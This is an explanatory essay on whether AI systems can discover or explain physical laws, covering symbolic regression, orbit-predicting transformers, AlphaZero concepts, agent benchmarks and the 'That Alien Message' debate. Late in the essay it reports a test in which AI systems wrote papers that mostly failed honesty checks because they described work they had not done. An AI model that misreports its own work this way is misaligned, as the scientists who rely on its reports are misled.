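δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the masses and distances of its neighbours, and the Cs are constants fitted to the data. Some of this makes physical sense, because heavy, nearby neighbours count for more. But nobody has derived the rest from gravity, and the formula has seven adjustable constants where the scientists' version has three. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist on the team (not Miles Cranmer, the study's first author), told Quanta Magazine that the equation describes the data very well but is "lacking the story about how you get there".

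*Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) defines a model as interpretable if people can trace succinctly how its output follows from its input. The dark-matter formula meets this definition even though it doesn't explain anything. But a formula can sometimes lead researchers to an explanation. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) describes formulas extracted from a network that estimates how much matter the Universe contains. These formulas showed that the network relied on the relative speeds of halos a few million light years apart, which the researchers could connect to existing methods that infer the amount of matter from how galaxies move.

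### Finding families of particles

Some patterns in physics are groupings rather than formulas. By the early 1960s, physicists had discovered dozens of hadrons, particles that feel the strong nuclear force. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman sorted them into families in a scheme known as the Eightfold Way, which led to the idea that hadrons consist of quarks.

In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo (2025) tested whether simple machine learning could find the same families. They gave a program the mass, spin and lifetime of 36 hadrons and some lighter particles such as the electron. It placed similar particles close together on a flat map, and another program divided the map into five clusters, which largely matched the families. In a separate test, a program that saw only what each particle decays into separated most of the hadrons into their two main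 types, baryons and mesons. It grouped the proton and the neutron, both baryons, with the mesons because their decays gave it little information.

The data combine particles from the discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s with modern values for their masses and lifetimes, although WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) describes the data as coming from those discoveries. Sorting the particles was also easier than it sounds, because each of the four hadron families has a different spin, so spin alone nearly separates them. Abdelhaq and colleagues included the electron and its relatives, which have the same spin as the proton, partly to check whether the grouping depended on spin alone. The lightest of these particles formed their own cluster. People set the number of clusters to five, though a method that needs no preset number gave similar groups.

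The Eightfold Way became famous for predicting a new particle. In one family of particles, the masses rise in nearly equal steps, from about 1,232 to 1,385 to 1,533 megaelectronvolts (MeV, thousandths of a GeV). In 1962 Gell-Mann predicted another particle one step higher, near 1,680 MeV, and in 1964 physicists found it, the Ω⁻, at about 1,672 MeV. The clustering program couldn't make this prediction, because its data already included the Ω⁻ and a cluster has no gap to show that a member is missing.

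A formula can do this job. *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022) describes an evolutionary search that recovered the rule relating the masses within these families, using only the masses of baryons as data. For the proton's family, the rule is

2(N + Ξ) = 3Λ + Σ

where each letter stands for the average mass of one type of particle. The left side comes to about 4,514 MeV and the right to 4,540, so a physicist who knows three of the masses can work out the fourth to within a few percent. Programs can also look directly for symmetries, changes that leave the laws of physics the same. Quanta Magazine reports that Rose Yu's group at the University of California, San Diego, found the symmetry behind Einstein's special relativity in LHC data.

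None of these programs explained why the families exist. Abdelhaq and colleagues did not try to identify the mathematical symmetry behind their clusters, and they left recovering quarks and forces to future work.

### Whether an orbit predictor has learned gravity

A network might contain a law that nobody has extracted. To test for this, researchers train networks on data from a law they already know, then look for that law inside the networks.

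Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones and did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well one set of numbers matches another. A perfect match scores 1.)

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network new tasks with few examples. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics can answer a new question about a planet from very little data, because the answer depends only on the masses, positions and velocities involved. A network that had learned mechanics should also generalise from these quantities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, retrained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. Orbits in very different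 states often got similar answers, and orbits in nearly the same state got different ones.

The researchers also retrained the network to predict the force of gravity and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, this produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance, whereas Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law all five times. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so a strange one means little by itself, but five unrelated formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions followed no single law.

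Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks then predicted legal moves nearly every time. When the researchers retrained them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

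Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values represented force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise where it applied. Newer models have since replaced all three.

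*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the transformer's failure to choices in its training. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which bins are neighbours and learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the numbers the network uses to represent the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out a planet's distance from the Sun, which it needs to calculate an inverse-square force.

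Giving the network ordinary coordinates solves this problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

It still did not represent the force precisely until they limited how much of the past it could see. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to calculate the next:

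r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + g·Δt²

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations, and g is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. A network given only two positions almost has to calculate g to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues could read the force from such a network's internal numbers with an R² of about 0.999. For a network given 100 positions, that R² fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. This network seemed to use Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and following it to the next one.

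The Kepler-like network also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like network would do better in situations unlike those it was trained on.

The researchers' success depended on already knowing Newton's law. They chose two positions because Newton's equation needs two, and they looked for the force because they knew it mattered. For an unknown law, researchers wouldn't know how much of the past to hide from the network or which quantity to look for. Every simulated planet also circled a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass, which is what Newton's formula adds to Kepler's. As Vafa and colleagues point out, reading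 a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have extracted concepts from a chess network without knowing in advance what they were. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contained many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack.

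They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, applied to the network's internal numbers, z. They took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered, and searched for the simplest v that satisfies

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at each step. Such a v measures something that the preferred plan has more of. In other cases they reversed the inequality, to find things that the plan avoids.

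Most of these candidates were of no use, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then discarded concepts that they could describe just as well using patterns from human games, which removed 27 percent of the rest.

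Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25 to 47 percent. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

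In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move weakened the Black king's defences. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

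Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Four grandmasters is a small sample, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The players may also have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for general improvement in the student networks by training some on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's.

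The grandmasters seem to have gained a skill rather than a statement they could write down. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves and warn that these may be incomplete. Such a skill is an important part of understanding on de Regt's account. The experiment also somewhat supports Krenn and colleagues' belief that a machine that understands something can explain it to a person. But the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

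The rules of chess are short, complete and known, and players can test an idea by playing it out. Designing a gravitational-wave detector in a simulator is similar, since the equations are known and the hard part is finding what follows from them. Looking for an unknown law is different, because nobody knows the rules and each test needs a new measurement. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to check there than at the frontiers of science. They also relied on grandmasters' skill at learning from examples. They note that other fields may need a new language to describe what machines have learned.

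### What the readable part leaves out

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, thinks that such efforts miss what makes networks powerful. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) gives the example of identifying top quarks. Physicists traditionally look for signs of a W boson among the particles a top quark leaves behind. A network trained on simulated collisions, without this guidance, does significantly better. Researchers can extract quantities that people can understand from the network, but Schwartz writes that "the machine always does better than these observables alone". He thinks this advantage is the key to the network's power and expects it to grow.

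Schwartz gives no figures for the margin. The CMS physicists' recovery of the top quark can't measure it either, because they gave their classifier only readable quantities. If Schwartz is right about the margin, it could come from a deep structure that people have missed, or from many small correlations with no law behind them.

In Schwartz's own example, the network's margin over readable quantities can't come from an unknown law of nature, because the network learned from simulated collisions, and people wrote the simulator using the Standard Model and some approximations. The best possible classifier would compare the probability that a top quark would produce the observed particles with the probability that an ordinary quark or gluon would. Each probability is a sum over the enormous number of ways the original particle could have split and radiated to leave those particles. These sums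 have no short form, even though physicists know the rules for each split and those rules are short. A network that approximates the sums well will beat any handful of readable quantities. The margin would then be beyond human grasp in practice, like the paths of all the molecules in a gas.

Some of the margin may come from quirks of the simulator rather than from physics. A top-quark network could learn those quirks, as the networks that estimated the Universe's matter from one galaxy did.

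Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter study includes a more direct test on a different problem. The researchers hid the densest 20 percent of halos, trained a network on the rest and extracted a formula, which had the same form as before. On the training halos, the average error was 0.0634 for the network and 0.0811 for the formula, an advantage of the kind Schwartz describes. On the hidden halos, the formula's error rose only slightly, to 0.0892, while the network's more than doubled, to 0.142. The network's advantage therefore came from patterns that held only in the range it had seen. Part of it may have been memorisation, since it was measured on the training data. This is one counterexample to Schwartz's "always", though a larger network trained on more varied data might have done better.

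The history of Mercury's orbit supports Schwartz's side better than his own argument does. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Einstein explained all of this discrepancy with general relativity, although it was small enough to attribute easily to many minor influences. A small discrepancy can therefore result from a deep law, but in this case people found the law and could understand it.

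Researchers could look for something similar in a network by adding readable quantities one at a time to a simpler model and checking how closely its accuracy approaches the network's. If a single quantity closed most of the gap, the network had probably found something that people can name. If each quantity closed only a little of it, the network was more likely relying on many small correlations. If the gap never closed, either explanation would still be possible, and researchers would have to test the network on new detectors, energies and simulators. If its unexplained advantage held up there, as Kepler's law holds for Neptune as well as Jupiter, that would be good evidence of a law that nobody had yet written down.

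## Tests of whether AI agents can discover unknown laws

An AI agent that receives planetary data and reports an inverse-square law may have discovered the law or remembered it. Language models are trained on so much physics that real phenomena are a poor test of discovery. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, many of which need formulas from research papers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 with internet access and 46 without it, which gives an idea of how much the models retain.

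Researchers therefore build simulated worlds with invented laws. An agent experiments inside the simulation, and the designers compare its conclusions with the law they wrote. Such worlds also contain a phenomenon that ordinary physics can't explain, which the agents at the optical benches never encountered.

The invented laws must be unfamiliar enough that an agent can't guess their form. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverPhysics* that an earlier test, NewtonBench, alters familiar laws but keeps their general form, so an agent knows roughly what to look for. Even so, leading models solved only about 30 percent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and a little noise in the data halved their scores.

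### Twenty-two invented worlds

DiscoverPhysics, released in May 2026, has 22 worlds in which a few particles move on a flat surface. In one world, the force between particles fades exponentially with distance. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In a third, the force follows one law at short range and another at long range because of an extra dimension. The agent learns from the opening prompt that the laws may differ from ours but gets no hint of how.

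The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In a typical round, it releases test particles, choosing where each one starts, how fast it moves, how strongly it responds to forces and when to measure it. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities, with random noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data collected so far. At the end, it submits the law as computer code with a short written explanation.

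The code and the explanation get separate scores. The code has to predict the paths of particles that the agent has never seen, and its error is

error = (average squared distance between predicted and true positions) / (variance of the true positions)

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation out of ten using a rubric that people wrote for each world. For the exponentially fading force, the agent must recognise the fading, estimate its range to within a factor of two and say what each particle's adjustable property does to get full marks. An agent that reports an ordinary power law can get at most six. To pass a world, the agent needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation mark of at least nine.

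In the oscillator world, a particle fixed at the centre first attracts a moving particle, then repels it, then attracts it again. The moving particle's acceleration towards the centre is

a = (5/2π) · (p₁/p₂) · cos(πt/2) / r

Here r is the distance between the particles, p₁ is the strength of the fixed particle, p₂ is the inertia of the moving one and t is time. The force weakens as 1/r rather than 1/r² because its influence spreads around a circle on a flat surface instead of over a sphere. The cosine changes sign every two units of time.

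Wiemann and colleagues compare two attempts at this world by Claude Opus 4.7, which differed only in the model's random choices as it wrote. Both began with test particles at a range of positions and times. In the first attempt, the agent noticed that the velocities swung back and forth, so it measured over much longer periods. It concluded that the force itself changes with time, fitted the constants and submitted the correct law after four rounds.

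In the second attempt, the agent saw that the early motion fitted a 1/r force and then ran only very short experiments. The cosine falls by only about 1 percent in the first tenth of a time unit, too little to detect through the noise, so every new measurement agreed with the incomplete law and none could have shown it to be wrong. The agent requested a fit, which failed because of an error, then ran even shorter experiments and confidently submitted a constant 1/r force in round five.

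Eleven models each made five attempts at every world. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, though only about a quarter of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with about a fifth of Claude's average error, but passed only eight worlds. The best open model passed two.

The two leading models, Claude and GPT-5.5, had average explanation scores of 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from zero to one, which are too close to separate them. They differed more clearly when the researchers varied the number of rounds. Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's showed no noticeable improvement after four, even though its predictions became more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a formula early and then adjusts its constants, which improves the predictions without bringing the formula closer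 to the law.

Both models failed consistently when the cause was invisible. The dark-matter world has 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. Neither model ever proposed that anything was hidden, though both must have been trained on a great deal of text about dark matter. Claude instead made the visible particles pull harder, and GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre.

Some failures had little to do with understanding. In a world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the correct law in four of five attempts but failed because its code broke down when a test particle passed straight through the centre. Stronger models have also appeared since May, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

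The worlds are also built from ideas that physicists invented for our own Universe, such as exponentially fading forces, extra dimensions and dark matter. An agent can therefore pass by recognising which known idea fits an unfamiliar world, without forming a concept that people lack.

### Whether agents change their minds

An agent can reach the right answer without responding properly to evidence. Wiemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which examined written records of agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records, and only 26 percent showed an agent revising a belief because a result had refuted it. This pattern appeared even when the agents' final answers were correct.

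In some failed attempts in DiscoverPhysics, the agents didn't act on evidence that their law was wrong. In one attempt at the dark-matter world, Claude Opus 4.7 measured accelerations near the visible particles that were 6.7 times larger than its law allowed, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. Another world has three kinds of particle that look the same but exert different forces. Claude twice worked out from the data that the particles differed, then dismissed the result as overfitting. In the same world, GPT-5.5 ran four fits in a row that all stalled at the same large error, but didn't try a different kind of law.

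The two models seem to have different weaknesses. Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 failed attempts by their main cause, though this meant it was classifying its own failures as well as GPT-5.5's. Nine of GPT-5.5's 20 failures came from never considering the right kind of law, compared with six of Claude's 30. Eight of Claude's failures came from experiments that couldn't distinguish between rival explanations.

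Agents sometimes handle unreliable data well. When the researchers made the noise in one world ten times stronger, Claude noticed that identical experiments gave very different results, and it planned longer runs and repeated trials to average out the noise. Its explanations of that world stayed good.

### Exploring without a task

DiscoverPhysics agents know that there is a law to find, but scientists often have to notice for themselves that something is odd. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can do this in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, using a system named LongChang. The agent is placed in a simulated glass room with coloured balls, boxes and floor tiles. Its instructions describe the available actions and tell it to explore freely and report what it learns, but they don't mention strange physics.

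Fourteen versions of the room each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, with an acceleration of

a = g / √m

where m is the mass in the simulation's units and g is the usual acceleration. A ball with four times the mass therefore gains speed half as fast. In other rooms, balls swap colours when they touch, or one ball copies another's launch 12 seconds later. The agent has up to 100 turns to push, throw, hold and release objects, and it can design its own apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

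A report counts as a discovery only if it passes two checks by another language model. The report must identify the altered law, including the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it, and the recorded experiments must support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in seven of its 42 attempts (16.7 percent), and none of the other 11 models passed both in any attempt.

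One of these models, Claude Opus 5, scored zero even though it identified the altered law in seven attempts, against eight for GPT-6 Astra, because none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra's reports nearly always passed that check but usually failed the other check because they were incomplete. For example, it showed that two red balls attract each other but didn't find out how the attraction changes with distance. The two models' scores thus differ mostly because GPT-6 Astra supported its claims more carefully.

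In one room, a constant force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was preparing a collision when the stationary red ball began to move by itself. The model discovered the law by postponing the collision, timing the delay and checking whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests.

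GPT-6 Astra also designed a good test in the room where balls swap colours. After a red ball and a blue ball collided, each had the other's colour, and a second collision restored the originals. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra therefore made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if they were exchanging colours, but turn blue if they were flipping. They stayed red. Claude failed to run this kind of experiment in the oscillator world.

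The researchers then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. Telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue for each room raised its discovery rate to 28.6 percent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no real difference (14.3 percent), because it stopped after about 40 turns either way. Removing the option to build apparatus lowered the rate to 4.8 percent. Guidance and apparatus each changed the total by only five discoveries in 42 attempts, so chance could explain much of both differences.

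Some models also reported strange physics where there was none. In the ordinary room, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming altered laws or for explaining ordinary events without adequate evidence. DeepSeek Flash decided that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after the same push, but the ball was already moving before each push, so it may have started faster. The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's three reports on this room. Such false findings matter for real instruments, where most surprises turn out to be faults or mistakes.

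### Research problems that people have partly solved

An invented law can be simpler than anything in current research. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 26 real scientific problems that people have made progress on but not finished. Ten are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, and the rest in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. One is to explain why the ice in Antarctic ice shelves deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

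An agent has four hours to explain the puzzling observations, with a simulator or similar software for running experiments. It can search the web, but the researchers block access to the studies behind each problem. It submits an explanation of the mechanism, a program that uses that explanation to make predictions, and a record of its experiments.

The researchers score the program on unseen data. Two language models then judge whether the proposed mechanism answers a set of yes-or-no questions, 306 in all, about what a perfect mechanism would explain. They also check whether it respects basic constraints of the field. For comparison, the researchers score the best solutions human scientists have found so far in the same way.

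| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems with a broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two best agents almost match people at prediction but fall well behind on insight. Experts who read the agents' records found several causes. In a problem about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strengths of connections between nerve cells until its model gave the right response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In a problem about a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that a result came from a numerical setting but did not change the setting to test this. A fusion expert compared its work on this problem to that of a master's student.

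The comparison favours people in some ways. Scientists had far longer than four hours, and many of the insight questions came from their published findings, so their solutions were bound to answer a good share of them. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance raised its insight score on the two problems where the researchers tried it, but real scientists have no such list when they meet a strange observation.

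In another way, the comparison favors the agents, because the judges could run simulations to work out what followed from a mechanism. Without the simulator, they credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 22.7 percent of the insights instead of 42.4 percent. Much of its higher score therefore came from consequences that the agent had not worked out itself.

### Problems with a definite answer

Agents do far better when someone has already turned the physics into a question with one right answer. Scores on CritPt, a set of 71 research-level problems of this kind, have risen quickly. When *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set, the best model without tools, GPT-5, averaged 4 percent. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent, which still suggested that advanced physics was hard for AI.

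Much of that difficulty came from flaws in the questions and marking. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked CritPt and five other tests. On four of the tests, they reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and found the model at fault in only 12. In the others, the question was unclear, the official answer was wrong or the marking program rejected a correct answer. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic material without saying which of two conventions to use, though their answers differ by a factor of four.

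The physicists reviewed 56 of the CritPt problems, repaired them where necessary and kept 54. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5 percent on those 54 and solved 94.4 percent of them at least once in four attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original score, because the questions, the reference answers and the marking all changed. But even if the model had failed all 16 other problems, its average over the original 70 would have been about 67 percent, twice the original score.

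The newer GPT-6 Astra has come close to the maximum score on this kind of test. Each TheoPhysEval problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved them at an average cost of under three dollars. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as extending known results with known techniques. Before physicists reach such a calculation, they have to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. According to Sky News Arabia, Suvrat Raju, who helped start the project, thinks current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying.

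Ansari and colleagues gave several unsolved problems in theoretical physics to AI agents like those that had succeeded in mathematics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on 15 open scientific problems. None of the papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who had supplied the problems, and about 114 failed honesty checks, mostly because the systems described work they had not done.

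### The limits of an answer key

All the discovery tests above grade an agent's explanation against a key prepared in advance. People wrote the keys for DiscoverPhysics and EurekaBench, and a language model wrote LongChang's altered laws. In an invented world, the designers already know the whole law, so an agent with full marks has found only what they knew. In EurekaBench, the human solutions answer about 70 percent of the questions and some of the rest are still open, so an agent could in principle go beyond current science, but only on questions that experts had thought to ask. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that explained some other phenomenon, or predicted an effect nobody had considered, would get no credit.

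A key can also penalise an agent for putting the right law in unexpected terms. In one DiscoverPhysics world, the designers altered the equation that links a particle to the field around it by raising one of its operators to a power, α. Qwen3.5, an open model, reported an inverse-square force, and its code predicted unseen motion almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation five out of ten, because it did not mention the altered operator. In two dimensions, however, such an equation gives

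force ∝ 1/r^(3 − 2α)

so α = ½ produces exactly an inverse-square force. The constant would be 1/2π, or about 0.16, which is the value Qwen3.5 reported. If the designers used α = ½, as the accurate predictions suggest, no experiment on these two particles could have distinguished the agent's law from theirs.

When a problem has a definite answer, people can discover that the machine is right and the answer key is wrong. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved almost 90 percent of the TheoPhysEval problems. When the researchers showed it the official answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in those answers. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that one of the errors was his. The people who wrote the problems could correct the key because they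 could follow the argument and recheck their own steps. If an explanation relied on concepts that its examiners lacked, they could not correct the key this way and might mark the explanation as a failure.

Some researchers test AI systems without an answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because people can check the decisive steps of a solution fairly clearly. Four language models judge each attempt, and they counted 14 percent of GPT-6 Astra's attempts as solutions. This method can credit answers that nobody has written down, but the result depends on what the judges can follow. Geng and colleagues suspect that their model judges sometimes accept confident conclusions too easily. In the Carnegie Mellon test, where GPT-6 Astra was the judge, scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds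 of the time.

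## How much can be learned from the available data

An AI system that reasons better than any physicist still needs measurements, and people disagree about how far better reasoning could make up for missing data. The boldest claim is that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, could arrive at general relativity from three frames of video.

### Three frames of a falling apple

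The claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. Over about seven weeks, they send roughly four million bits, which form a single picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From these few pictures, people work out that the objects shown are in a five-dimensional space, and they infer much of the physics that governs how those objects move.

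Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. A Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. (A Bayesian reasoner gives every hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each new observation.) The third frame matters because measuring an acceleration takes three positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, at equal intervals Δt:

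a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a detailed reply in 2023. It attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote: that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the system's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. titotal accepts that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the system would think of the equations, but points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write them down too.

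The reply succeeds against the stronger claim. For a Bayesian, new data change the odds between two theories by a single factor:

new odds = old odds × P(data | first theory) / P(data | second theory)

If general relativity and Newton's theory predict the same pixels, the video doesn't change the odds between them. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres in three frames at 30 frames a second. General relativity's corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion, so the two predictions of the apple's position differ by less than the width of an atom. The frames can't even distinguish Newton's law from the simpler rule that everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, because under Newton's law gravity weakens by only three parts in ten million for each metre of height.

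titotal makes a similar point with two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. They attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with several billion times as much. titotal then makes the resulting acceleration about ten times too small. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would meet in a little over a day, not five days, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. A webcam pixel covers something like half a millimetre at that distance, so the argument survives the slip. Henry Cavendish did measure such a force in the 1790s, but with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

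Other steps in the reply are weaker. Newton's theory predicts that two apples falling side by side won't visibly move towards each other, yet titotal counts this as evidence against the theory. titotal also suggests that the system might explain the fall by supposing that its camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein built general relativity on almost the same thought, that someone in a closed cabin can't tell gravity from acceleration. A system that took the spaceship explanation seriously would be some way towards general relativity as a hypothesis, which is all Yudkowsky claimed.

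The blogger titotal also objects that Newton's explanation needs an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, which makes it less plausible by Ockham's razor. Whether this objection holds depends on what makes a theory simple. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the shorter programs. A program can specify an enormous mass in a few symbols, so the Earth's mass adds very little to its length. The procedure would still favour constant acceleration, because that rule is shorter and fits the data equally well.

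titotal's most effective argument is a trick. The apple and the grass in the blog post's pictures are computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A viewer who deduced general relativity from those pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limit on how much can be inferred from data is very high. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. If a program for general relativity took a few thousand bits to write, a few thousand perfectly informative bits could in principle single it out, and one uncompressed webcam frame contains millions. But in a frame of a falling apple, most of those bits describe the apple's skin and the lighting. As titotal observes, in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera provides no more information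 than a Game Boy camera would, and the 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

The observations that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from telescopes. One was the drift in Mercury's orbit. titotal gives this as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's figure in 1859; later work raised it to 43. Another was the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun. titotal expects that an AI would still need such measurements to work out the laws of physics, but would do so far faster than people did.

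### What a better analysis is worth

When the data do contain the answer, better analysis can replace a good deal of measurement. Suppose that a detector records 10 events from a new particle among 100 background events. Physicists estimate how far a signal stands out by dividing it by the square root of the background, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

10 / √100 = 1 standard deviation

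Now suppose that a classifier keeps all 10 signal events and only 4 of the background events:

10 / √4 = 5 standard deviations

Without the classifier, physicists would have to collect more data. With n times as much, the signal is 10n and the background 100n, so the significance is 10n/√(100n) = √n. Reaching a significance of 5 would take 25 times the data. A collider that had already run for a year would have to run for another 24 years.

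The approximation is rough when the counts are this small. If physicists expect 4 background events, chance alone will produce 14 or more about 8 times in 100,000. That corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations rather than 5. By this calculation, using the classifier is equivalent to collecting about 15 times as much data, rather than 25 times.

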